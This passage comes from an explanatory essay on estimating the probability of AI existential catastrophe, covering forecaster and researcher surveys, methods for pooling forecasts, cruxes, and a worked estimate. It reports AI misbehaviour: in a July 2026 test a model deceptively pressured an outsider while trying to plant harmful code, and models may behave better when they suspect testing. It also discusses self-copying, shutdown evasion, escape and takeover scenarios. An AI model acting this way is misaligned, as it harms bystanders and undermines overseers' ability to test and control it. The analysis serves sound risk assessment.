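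By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did substantially better than educated members of the public. Both groups overestimated improvements in climate technology and underestimated progress in AI. For example, experts had given AI an 8.6% chance of winning a Mathematical Olympiad gold medal, and superforecasters had given it 2.3%.

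This record is a reason to think that both groups expected powerful AI too late, and so to raise both of their risk estimates somewhat, though it doesn't show by how much. Judging by their later answers on Carlsmith's premises, the superforecasters were optimistic mainly because they expected people to keep control of AI, and none of the settled questions could test that.

Superforecasters also no longer expect slower AI progress than experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on a survey in spring 2026, the median superforecaster expected that by 2028 AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, and the median member of the public said 2037.

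Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of forecasters, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. The group's median forecasts for 2025 were mostly accurate on tests related to AI research. One year of good benchmark forecasts is modest evidence against the idea that only people who misjudge the technology fear it.

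### Surveys of AI researchers

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in the newest survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A researcher could hold that view whether they put the probability of catastrophe at 2% or 50%, so this result can't supply a fallback estimate. The most recent survey with a comparable risk figure appears to be the one from 2024 that Scott Alexander cited, with a median of at least 10%.

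*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. A randomly chosen 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Others answered slightly different versions of the question, one of which set a limit of a hundred years, and the medians were all 5% or 10%.

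Only 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited took part, so critics suspected that worried people had been more likely to answer. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by Katja Grace, gives good reasons to doubt this. The invitation described the subject as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so leaving out the people most likely to have a cause to promote would not have changed the median.

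People who could barely remember thinking about the question gave the same median answer as everyone else, which may also mean that 5% is what many people write when something seems unlikely but not absurd. If so, the figure would be a poor guide to what careful study would show.

The wording of the questions is another problem. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read them and declined to take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his objection that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity with extinction. AI Impacts replies that half of the respondents considered everyday harms such as misinformation before seeing any mention of extinction.

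Answers to questions of this kind can still depend heavily on phrasing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers' median dates for two descriptions of AI that can do human work differed by more than 69 years. Estimates of small probabilities are even more sensitive to phrasing. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for a "1 in X" chance, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

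Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, "What worries you most about AI?", a question worded to avoid suggesting any answer. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the replies did not show a profession fixated on extinction. But a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still name fraud or misinformation first, because those harms are already happening. The response rate was also only 4%.

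The MIT and University of Queensland figures discussed earlier don't measure existential risk, because the study behind them, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic. MIT Sloan reports that the researchers also warn against combining the figures, because the categories overlap. Someone who ignored this and treated the 18 risks that the experts put above 10% as independent, at 10% each, would get an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030.

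### A self-selected audience

The choice of respondents can greatly affect the result. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the general question from the 2023 survey to people who came to hear Nate Soares talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard in March 2026. Before the talk, the median answer among the 89 people who completed both questionnaires was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' 5%.

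Selection alone could produce such a gap. Imagine a town of 1,000 people in which 100 think the risk is 60% and 900 think it is 5%. If a fifth of the first group and one in a hundred of the second attend a talk on the subject, the audience will contain 20 people who think the risk is 60% and 9 who think it is 5%. The median estimate in the audience will be 60%, although the median in the town is 5%.

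The Harvard result has other causes too. Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which rules out many ways to avoid a catastrophe. They also had people choose from ranges instead of writing in their own answer, and AI had advanced a lot since 2023.

After a 13-minute talk, a conversation that included counterarguments, and audience questions, the median moved to the range of 60% to 80%. The median exaggerates the change, since 61% of people gave the same answer as before and the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among those who had heard a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. This fits Gowers's layers, because the arguments were new to the first group and probably familiar to the second, though ten people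 are too few to show much. The rise is evidence about how persuasive the event was, so someone who has already read the book learns almost nothing about AI from knowing that others were persuaded.

### Forecasts made by AI systems

Philip Tetlock, whose research made superforecasters well known, is involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems estimate the chance of AI disasters. These range from a thousand deaths or a billion pounds in losses to the death of a tenth of humanity. Harford (2026) reports in *The problem with P(doom)* that the AI forecasters put the chance of the largest disaster at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%.

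The smaller disasters are the most useful part of this design because people can check some of those forecasts within a few years and adjust their trust in the rest. However, accuracy on smaller disasters is only weak evidence of accuracy on larger ones. A system could predict costly software failures well and still be wrong about whether people would keep control of superintelligence. The largest event in the set also might not be an existential catastrophe.

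Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the 2023 survey's question. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. The models' median is higher than the Outlook's figures but doesn't contradict them, because Kauk's question had no deadline and included disempowerment.

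It would be easy to mistake this agreement for strong evidence. The models learned from much of the same text, including published surveys of experts, and 18% of their explanations mentioned polls, experts, forecasters or the like. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. If *n* equally reliable forecasts have errors with a correlation of ρ between each pair, their average is worth about

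n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. With 241 models and an illustrative correlation of 0.5, that is only two.

More reasoning hardly changed the models' estimates, which suggests that they may have recalled a familiar number instead of working one out. However, the typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive. This is some evidence against recall, because expensive models tend to be more capable and might identify dangers that weaker ones miss. But the difference might instead come from how their developers trained them. Until someone repeats the test on models trained without published estimates, the 10% estimate deserves little more weight than the human writing it came from.

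### Two ways to average forecasts

Someone with several forecasts and no reason to prefer one can average the probabilities by adding them and dividing by how many there are. She can also average the odds, by multiplying them together and taking the *n*th root:

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n).

This second average is the *geometric mean of the odds*, which she can convert back into a probability. For the tournament's two extinction figures, 0.38% and 3%, the mean probability is 1.7% and the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.1%. The choice matters much more when the estimates are far apart. For Thorstad's 0.00002% and Soares's 77%, the two methods give 38.5% and 0.08%.

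Averaging probabilities makes sense if one of the forecasters has the right picture of the world and the person combining the forecasts can't tell which. The insurer in the earlier example used the mean for the same reason. Averaging also keeps totals consistent. If two routes can't both happen, the average probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their average probabilities, which is not generally true when odds are pooled.

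Pooling odds by taking their geometric mean treats each forecast as a reading of the evidence, and it gives the same result whether new evidence is applied before or after pooling. Suppose two people give 1% and 50%, and then both learn something with a likelihood ratio of 3. Pooling their odds gives 23% in either order. Averaging their probabilities gives 51% if they average first and then update, but 39% if they update first. The disadvantage of pooling odds is that one extreme answer can dominate. Some researchers in the 2023 survey answered 0% and others 100%, so the geometric mean of all their odds is undefined.

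The mean probability is usually the safer choice for a fallback estimate, because the main doubt is about whose picture of the world is right. If the two averages differ greatly, the person making the estimate should say so and give both, since the result then depends heavily on which average she chooses.

Neither average accounts for how much information the forecasters share. Suppose two people both start at 10%, and each finds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. Each then forecasts 25%, so both averages are also 25%. That is correct if they found the same evidence, but if they found independent evidence, the odds should be 1/9 × 3 × 3 = 1, a probability of 50%.

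### Deference and double counting

Deferring to a forecaster means moving one's estimate towards hers because she gave it. This counts her argument twice if it has already affected the estimate. A reader who builds her case from Carlsmith's premises, adopts most of his probabilities and then moves towards his total has used his reasoning once as an argument and again as testimony. Treating the researchers' 5% and the language models' 10% as independent sources is a similar mistake, since the surveys probably influenced the models.

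Readers can still have a reason to defer to a forecaster whose arguments they have read. A forecaster with a good record may weigh the same evidence better, so readers can use her forecast to correct their own mistakes in weighing it. She may also know things she did not write down. How much her forecast adds depends on how much it would surprise someone who already knew her arguments, and it adds very little if that person would have predicted it from them.

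Double counting can also build up as estimates pass from person to person. The 17.42% in the essay mentioned earlier already partly reflects superforecasters' opinions, so a reader who averages it with the superforecasters' figure counts their opinions twice. Forecasters can prevent this by publishing two estimates, one from their own reasoning and one after deferring to others, so that readers can combine only the estimates based on forecasters' own reasoning.

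The person whose argument yielded 12% could make the same mistake. If she took her 3% fallback from a group of experts, her 9.3% already includes their opinion. Averaging it with their 3% would count their opinion twice and lower her estimate to about 6%, even though she had learned nothing new.

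## Finding the evidence that would change the estimate

New evidence can change an estimate, even one that already allows for mistakes in the argument, so it helps to work out in advance which evidence would change it most. A *crux* is a question whose answer would substantially change a person's estimate. People who know their cruxes can study those instead of questions that are merely interesting, and two people who disagree can look for a question whose answer would bring their estimates closer together.

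### Two estimates that must average out

To find out whether a question is a crux, a person estimates the risk twice, once supposing the answer is yes and once supposing it is no. Suppose, for illustration, that Nadia puts the probability of existential catastrophe at 10%. She thinks there is a 30% chance that by the end of 2030 an AI system will escape its developer's control and stay at large for a month, and she would raise her estimate to 20% if one did. If none did, she should lower her estimate to about 6%, even though nothing would have happened, because the two estimates, weighted by the probability of each outcome, must average 10%.

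That would be inconsistent, because her present estimate has to be the weighted average of the two later ones, just as the overall estimate had to be a weighted sum of the figures for slow and rapid progress. If she would stay at 10% after a "no", her present estimate should be 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 10% = 13%. To keep it at 10%, her estimate after a "no" has to be (10% − 0.3 × 20%) / 0.7, or about 5.7%. If that seems too low to her, one of her other three figures is wrong.

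The same rule limits how far a "yes" can move her. If the chance of a "yes" is 30%, her estimate afterwards can't exceed about 33%, because 0.3 × 33% is about 10%, her current estimate. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently think there's more than a 10% chance they will ever raise it to 1%.

Nadia should also ask how learning whether an event had happened would change her estimate, which may differ from how the event itself would change the risk. A strict new law on AI might make catastrophe less likely, but governments tend to pass such laws when something has frightened them. So she could reasonably become more worried on hearing that the law had passed, even if she supported it.

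### Ranking cruxes by expected change

Nadia's estimate would rise by 10 percentage points after a "yes" and fall by 4.3 after a "no". On average, it would move by 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4.3, or about 6 points, in one direction or the other. Another question might have only a 1% chance of a "yes", but a "yes" would raise her estimate to 60%. A "no" would lower it to 9.5%, so the expected change is only 1 point. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, call an event like this "yes" a red flag. Nadia should know what she would do if it happened, but she will probably learn more by investigating the first question.

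Percentage points are a poor measure for people with very low estimates, since going from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles the risk but is a change of only a tenth of a point. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore ranks cruxes on a logarithmic scale. If a person's estimate moves from p to q, the size of the change is

D(q, p) = q log(q / p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q) / (1 − p)).

A question's *value of information* is the average of D over its two answers, weighted by their probabilities. The institute divides this by the largest possible value, which is what the person would gain from learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. Nadia's question scores 6.7% of the maximum, and very few real questions do as well.

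### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree work together to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence should change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023, as a sequel to its persuasion tournament. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The other 11 participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. The organisers chose the two groups because they disagreed, so the gap between their estimates is not a measure of how divided experts are in general.

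Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's position. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising ones into 33 questions to forecast in ten minutes each and four to forecast in about an hour each.

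The median sceptic began at 0.10% and ended at 0.12%. The median concerned participant went from 25% to 20%, but three of the six who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to the public and political reaction to GPT-4 rather than to anything a sceptic had told them. Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of the gap.

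The event they forecast was narrower than existential catastrophe as defined here. It included extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years, but not futures in which people survive without control. One concerned participant lowered a forecast partly because an AI takeover might not count as the event.

The table shows some of the strongest cruxes. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may not average to the group's overall estimate.

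| Question about events by 2030 | Group | Chance of yes | Risk after yes | Risk after no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates? | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32% |
| Do two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year? | Concerned | 11.5% | 40% | 19% |
| Does the median superforecaster give extinction from AI at least 5%? | Sceptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
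| Are top superforecasters over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100? | Sceptics | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% |
| Do evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown? | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 23% |
| The same question | Sceptics | 1% | 1% | 0.10% |

Each group's best crux was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. This is reasonable, since those people would presumably have seen new evidence, but it doesn't show what that evidence would be. It also does little to help the groups agree. If the alignment researchers became less worried, the median sceptic's estimate wouldn't change.

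The question about copying and shutdown was the best one for narrowing the gap. It asked whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would reach that finding. It was the strongest shared crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. In the median pair, a sceptic under the alias Blake put the probability of catastrophe at 0.2%, and a concerned participant, Yael, put it at 22.9%. Yael would move to 30.5% if the answer were yes and to 19.4% if it were no, while Blake would barely move either way. Learning the answer was expected to reduce their 22.7-point disagreement by 5.35%, or roughly one percentage point.

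Even that point appears only because the organisers combined Yael's 31.5% chance of a "yes" with Blake's 15%, which makes reassuring news likelier than Yael thinks. By Yael's own figures, the two later estimates average back to 22.9%, so Yael expects no convergence. Yael and Blake would probably move closer because Yael became less worried, rather than because both moved toward the middle.

Some popular topics were useless as cruxes. Neither faster American economic growth by 2030 nor a law requiring tests before AI systems are released would have changed the median person's estimate in either group. Growth in the world economy of more than 15% in a single year by 2070 mattered more, but ten participants said it would make catastrophe more likely and eight said less likely, since such growth could show either that AI had become very powerful or that people had managed to control it.

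Most of the remaining disagreement was about things nobody will observe by 2030. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. They also differed on how often AI systems would acquire goals that lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well societies would respond. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were close, with the concerned group giving a 40% chance and the sceptics a 30% chance to a set of very bad outcomes that included large falls in population or well-being.

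This reflected a deeper disagreement about method. Sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has. Concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. No single fact about AI is likely to settle which starting point is better.

There are good reasons not to rely heavily on any of these conditional estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues asked twice about a pair of incidents in which AI kills large and growing numbers of people. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said the incidents would raise their estimate to 37%. After about an hour, the answer was 17%, lower than the group's starting figure. Concerned participants also said new policies would hardly affect their forecasts, but several later changed them because of politicians' attention to AI.

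### Conditional trees

Opponents in the adversarial collaboration searched for cruxes together, whereas McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed people one at a time for *Conditional Trees*. A *conditional tree* starts from a person's present estimate and branches at each event that would change it, with a new estimate at the end of every branch. In interviews of about an hour, 21 experts and three superforecasters described the events that would worry them most at successive dates. The researchers turned these descriptions into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answers.

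Eight sceptical superforecasters spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions, then longer on the most promising ones and on popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. For later dates the ratio was eleven, but with so few forecasters that result could be due to chance.

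The top question for superforecasters, at 6.3% of the maximum score, was whether, by 2050, AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people and the world would fail to respond effectively. The second, at 3.6%, was whether, by 2030, AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections, housing or the internet. Most of that second score comes from one respondent, who gave the event only a 0.5% chance but would have raised the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Futures in which the event happens therefore made up half of this respondent's total risk, though the other respondents mostly thought the event would change little.

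Eleven concerned experts rated some of the same questions. They gave the highest rating, 14.7%, to whether the world would still lack a highly capable AI system that experts considered aligned in 2070. Their ratings averaged 5.9% of the maximum for questions due in 2050 or later, compared with 0.6% for those due by 2030. The most informative answers may therefore arrive too late to be useful.

Several cruxes together can change an estimate more than one alone. Superforecasters considered every combination of answers to four of their best questions. If all four turned out badly, their average estimate would be 10.7 times as high, and if none did, it would fall to about 0.3 times its present level. Nobody in the adversarial collaboration gave forecasts for combinations, so its cruxes may together explain more than 5% of the gap.

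### Which questions have been settled

Few of these questions have reached their deadlines. The earliest of the 75 is due in 2026, and most of the others in 2030 or later. However, some can resolve "yes" before their deadlines.

One question was whether there would be a warning shot involving deceptive AI by 2030. Any of three conditions was enough for a "yes", the easiest being that a leading company publicly reports deceptive behaviour by one of its own advanced models. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 behaved deceptively during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic's October 2026 report, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", so the answer is yes on the question's wording. Superforecasters had given this a 32% chance on average and experts 66%. The superforecasters had said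 that a "yes" would roughly triple their estimates of the chance of extinction, while the experts had said theirs would rise by only about a tenth.

The adversarial collaboration also asked whether AI would solve new mathematical problems by 2030. The median concerned participant gave this 10% and the median sceptic 20%. AI has since solved Navier–Stokes, among other famous problems, so this has also happened. This result surprised both groups, but by their own earlier figures it should hardly have changed their estimates of the risk.

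Another of the 75 questions was whether, by 2050, developers would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it sought power, for example by hacking or manipulating people. The July test involved conduct of this kind, but a yes also requires developers to try to disable or destroy the system. The breach of Hugging Face is relevant to METR's question, which runs to the end of 2030, but an AI that breaks out of one test has done much less than one that copies itself, gathers resources and evades shutdown.

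Someone who updates only when a question is settled will tend to have too high an estimate before the deadline, because a worrying "yes" can come at any time but a reassuring "no" can come only at the deadline. They can correct for this by lowering the estimate a little as time passes without the event. Suppose Nadia's estimate was 10%, and an escape would have raised it to 20%. If she gave a 30% chance of an escape, with half of that chance falling before today, and there has been no escape, her estimate should now be (10% − 0.15 × 20%) / 0.85, or 8.2%.

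Suppose a forecaster has said what her risk estimate would be if a question resolved "yes". When it does, she should weigh the actual event rather than automatically adopt that figure, because the event may be milder or worse than the typical "yes" she had in mind. For example, when asked about AI resisting shutdown, a pessimist may picture a system defying governments, while an optimist may picture a case that counts only on a technicality.

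### Weighing the July 2026 test

In the test, the model tried to get harmful code into a real software project run by someone outside the exercise, and used deception to pressure that person. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards against hacking were switched off.

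Suppose, for illustration, that two readers, Ruth and Omar, each give a 50% chance to the premise that present training methods tend to give capable AI systems goals that nobody intended. Ruth thinks the AI conduct described in the reports had a 60% chance of occurring if the premise is true and a 20% chance if it is false. Her likelihood ratio is 3, so she moves to 75%. Omar puts those chances at 60% and 50%, which gives a ratio of 1.2, so he moves only to about 55%. They can differ this much even if they read the same reports with equal care.

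Ruth and Omar may first disagree about what the premise means. If the model harmed a stranger only because doing so helped with its assigned task, Ruth might still call its goal unintended, since its makers wanted it to do the task without harming anyone. Omar might reserve "unintended goal" for the model's own lasting aims, and see this case as recklessness in pursuit of someone else's aim. They should agree on the wording before comparing ratios.

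Ruth and Omar may also disagree about what the model believed. If it thought the exercise was a simulation, it might have attacked without wanting to harm anybody. The institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real and unrelated person, but the rate of attacks didn't fall. That weakens this explanation, though the model may not have believed what it was told. When the researchers asked it separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. Ruth thinks this rules out simple ignorance. Omar can answer that a system that acts against its stated judgement may have no stable goals, which would make a long, patient bid for power less likely.

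The number of tests also matters. Suppose such conduct turns up in 5% of tests if the premise is true and 1% if it is false. The ratio is 5 for one test chosen in advance. But if evaluators run a hundred independent tests and the public hears about the worst, the chance of at least one such case is 99% if the premise is true and 63% if it is false, so the ratio is only 1.6. Someone who had already counted the Hugging Face breach, and had come to expect more incidents because of it, should lower her ratio further.

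The institute also found that newer Claude models attacked less often, which suggests that developers can train this conduct away. But the newer models also said more often that they were being tested, so they may have behaved better because they suspected a test. If so, their good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how they would behave elsewhere.

The same incident can also shift other premises in the opposite direction. It shows that evaluators can catch dangerous conduct before it does damage, which is a reason to think people might stop power-seeking before it goes too far. Suppose a reader starts with Carlsmith's original figures, then raises the premise about the difficulty of building safe systems from 40% to 50% and lowers the one about nearly everyone losing power from 40% to 36%. Her overall estimate rises only from 5.1% to 5.8%.

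Ruth and Omar could look for a crux of their own, such as the result of another replay in which the harmful step would not help with the assigned task. Omar expects the attacks to stop, and would move a long way towards Ruth's view if they continued. If they stopped, Ruth would have less reason to think the model had aims of its own, but she could still hold that a system willing to harm strangers whenever doing so helps with a task has a goal nobody intended.

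## One estimate worked from question to report

Ruth and Omar disagree about a single premise. How much this affects their estimates of the overall risk depends on the rest of the argument, so below is a complete estimate by an invented reader, Elena. Her numbers are illustrative, as are those of the two readers who disagree with her.

### The question and the premises

Elena asks how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by the end of 2050, given whatever progress and precautions actually occur. She also has to decide which event must happen by then. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several events people mean when they discuss AI timelines, such as AI taking over AI research, human decisions ceasing to affect the outcome, AI being visibly in charge, and everyone being dead. These events could be years apart. Elena uses the moment when human decisions can no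 longer change the outcome. A permanent loss of control in 2049 therefore counts even if nobody notices until 2055, but a takeover that people later reverse does not.

Her main route has four premises, and she judges each one on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

1. AI systems become better than top experts at most tasks (0.9).
2. Some of these systems have lasting, harmful goals that nobody intended (0.345).
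3. They seize power despite resistance (0.3).
4. People never get it back (0.8).

She gives the capability premise 0.9 because even fairly cautious researchers expect such systems well before 2050. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil sees only about a 20% chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, but gives 2040 as the median date for full automation. The remaining 0.1 covers a lasting ban, a war that stops the work, or a technical barrier.

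A more worried reader would go higher. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. A less worried reader might prefer the forecasts of the expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in spring 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens, which implies a chance of roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2050. The panel answered a slightly different question from Elena's, because its AGI had to outperform strong professionals in every non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Anyone who expects the systems to arrive that late should also lower their probabilities for the later premises.

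Elena splits the misalignment premise into cases. The objection she takes most seriously is that today's AI systems mostly treat people well, and that later ones will too because developers will train them in similar ways. Patel reports that an important source of disagreement between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo was how relevant today's good behaviour is. Barnett and colleagues find even the bad behaviour reassuring. They argue that people also flatter, cheat on coding tasks and go on antisemitic rants, so these behaviours are poor evidence that training produces alien drives.

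Elena gives this objection a 0.3 chance of being sound. Current systems could gain little by turning on people, so their good behaviour is weak evidence about systems that could get away with it. Even if the objection is sound, she gives the premise a 0.1 chance of being true, since human drives include cruelty and ambition, and one careless developer might be enough to make it true.

If the objection is unsound, Elena gives the premise a probability of 0.45. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports that Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. But several approaches together might do better, and AI systems might find a new one, so Elena's figure is a little below one half. Her overall probability for the premise is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.45 =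 0.345.

To judge the power premise, she has to assume that systems with harmful goals have already passed the developers' tests, which makes her trust the developers' other safeguards less. But the systems would still face governments, rival AI systems and the people who run the power stations. She settles on 0.3. As a check, she spreads this over the twenty years from 2031 to 2050 and gets about 1.8% a year. On the same basis, 0.1 would be about 0.5% a year and 0.6 about 4.5%.

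Christiano's figures suggest a much higher number. He made the estimate reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). He also gives a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. If both figures rest on the same assumptions, the chance of a takeover within the year, given that such a system exists, is about 0.10 / 0.33, or 30%. Elena's misalignment and power premises multiply to only about 10% for the whole period to 2050, although her systems need not be as powerful as Christiano's. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. Elena can't use that figure directly, because her question allows for a slowdown.

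She gives permanence a probability of 0.8 because systems that had beaten organised resistance would probably prevent people from resisting again. The other 0.2 covers the chance that the systems break down, fight each other or lose to AI systems that side with people. The probability of the whole route is 0.9 × 0.345 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 7.5%.

### The second route and the chance of a mistake

People could also use very capable AI to deliberately cause an existential catastrophe, or fight a war that AI makes far more destructive. Elena gives this second route a 3% chance if such systems exist.

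The Forecasting Research Institute's panel offers a rough check. Assuming rapid progress, its median expert gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. That figure covers takeovers and recoverable disasters as well as misuse, which might argue for an estimate below 3%, but it leaves out a regime that uses AI to hold power forever without killing many people. The median expert also gave roughly a 25% chance, again assuming rapid progress, that two of today's eight largest democracies become authoritarian by 2040. That would fall far short of humanity permanently losing control, but it makes the political version of the route harder to dismiss.

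Elena treats the two routes as independent once the systems exist. Given such systems, the first has a probability of 0.345 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0828, so the total is

0.9 × [1 − (1 − 0.0828) × (1 − 0.03)] = 9.9%.

The two routes are probably not independent, since weak governments would make both more likely, but assuming independence can't change the total much. The total would be 10.2% if the routes never happened together, and 7.5% if misuse happened only in futures that also had a takeover.

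Finally, Elena allows for having misunderstood the problem by giving her argument a 70% chance of being sound. If it is unsound, she falls back on 3%, which is between the panel's 1% for slow progress and 5% for rapid progress by 2050. The panel estimated the probability of a different event, so its figures are only a rough guide. Her final estimate is 0.7 × 9.9% + 0.3 × 3% = 7.8%.

### Where other readers would differ

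The table gives illustrative inputs for a less worried and a more worried reader. The last column shows what Elena's 7.8% would become if she adopted each reader's figure for that input and kept her own for the rest.

| Input | Less worried | Elena | More worried | Elena's result with only this changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very capable systems by 2050 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.98 | 4.0% to 8.5% |
| Lasting, harmful misalignment | 0.125 | 0.345 | 0.73 | 4.6% to 13.5% |
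| Seizing power despite resistance | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 4.5% to 12.9% |
| Permanence | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 6.6% to 8.8% |
| Misuse or conflict, given such systems | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 6.7% to 11.9% |
| Fallback | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 7.2% to 9.9% |
| Final estimate with all six | 0.8% | 7.8% | 36% | |

Misalignment and power are the inputs that matter most. The less worried reader gives the objection about good behaviour a 0.7 probability of being sound. She gives the premise 0.05 if the objection is sound and 0.3 if it isn't, so her overall probability for the premise is 0.125. The more worried reader gives the objection only 0.1. Like Elena, he gives the premise 0.1 if the objection is sound, but he raises the figure to 0.8 if it isn't. He might cite Lifland and colleagues, who think companies aren't on track to align even an AI that could replace their human researchers.

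Elena's final estimate would fall to 4.3% if she learned for certain that the objection was sound, and rise to 9.4% if she learned for certain that it was unsound. It would therefore be worth a lot of her time to find out whether systems keep behaving well when they could gain from behaving badly.

The power premise has a similar effect. If a critic convinced her that no AI system could ever take over, she would set this premise to zero, and her estimate would fall from about 8% to 2.8%. The remaining risk would come from misuse, conflict and the fallback.

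Changing one input at a time can also make an estimate look steadier than it is. A system that hides its goals well would be harder both to align and to stop, so someone who assigns a higher probability to the misalignment premise may have reason to do the same for the power premise. If Elena uses the more worried reader's figures for both, her estimate becomes 24%.

### A published estimate of 2.76%

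In June 2025 Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University, published a stepwise estimate of 2.76%. It was the first version of the 17.42% estimate mentioned earlier, and it used the same eleven claims. Robins gave these probabilities to the claims that mattered most:

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| AGI isn't coming soon | 15% |
| Intelligence brings moral goodness | 30% |
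| People would catch and stop a dangerous system | 20% |
| AI won't try to conquer the universe | 50% |
| People can align superintelligence if they try | 20% |
| Peace follows once they have | 80% |

Three other claims got 1% each, and together the steps gave a 30.6% chance of doom. Robins then multiplied this by 0.75 because past prophecies of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters expected humanity to be fine, and by 0.6 because company insiders and senior officials seemed unworried. These adjustments lowered the estimate to 2.76%.

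One strength of the steps is that Robins merged two overlapping claims and split the claim about conquest into three reasons why AI might not attempt it: it might have no goals of its own, be aligned without special effort, or not want to expand. Another is that anyone can follow how evidence changed the result. In *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, a debate with Shapira, the podcaster who drew up the list, Robins explained that he had cut his probability for alignment without special effort from 40% to 15% because of a paper from Anthropic. That lowered the conquest claim from 50% to 25% and raised the result of the steps from 30.6% to 37.5%.

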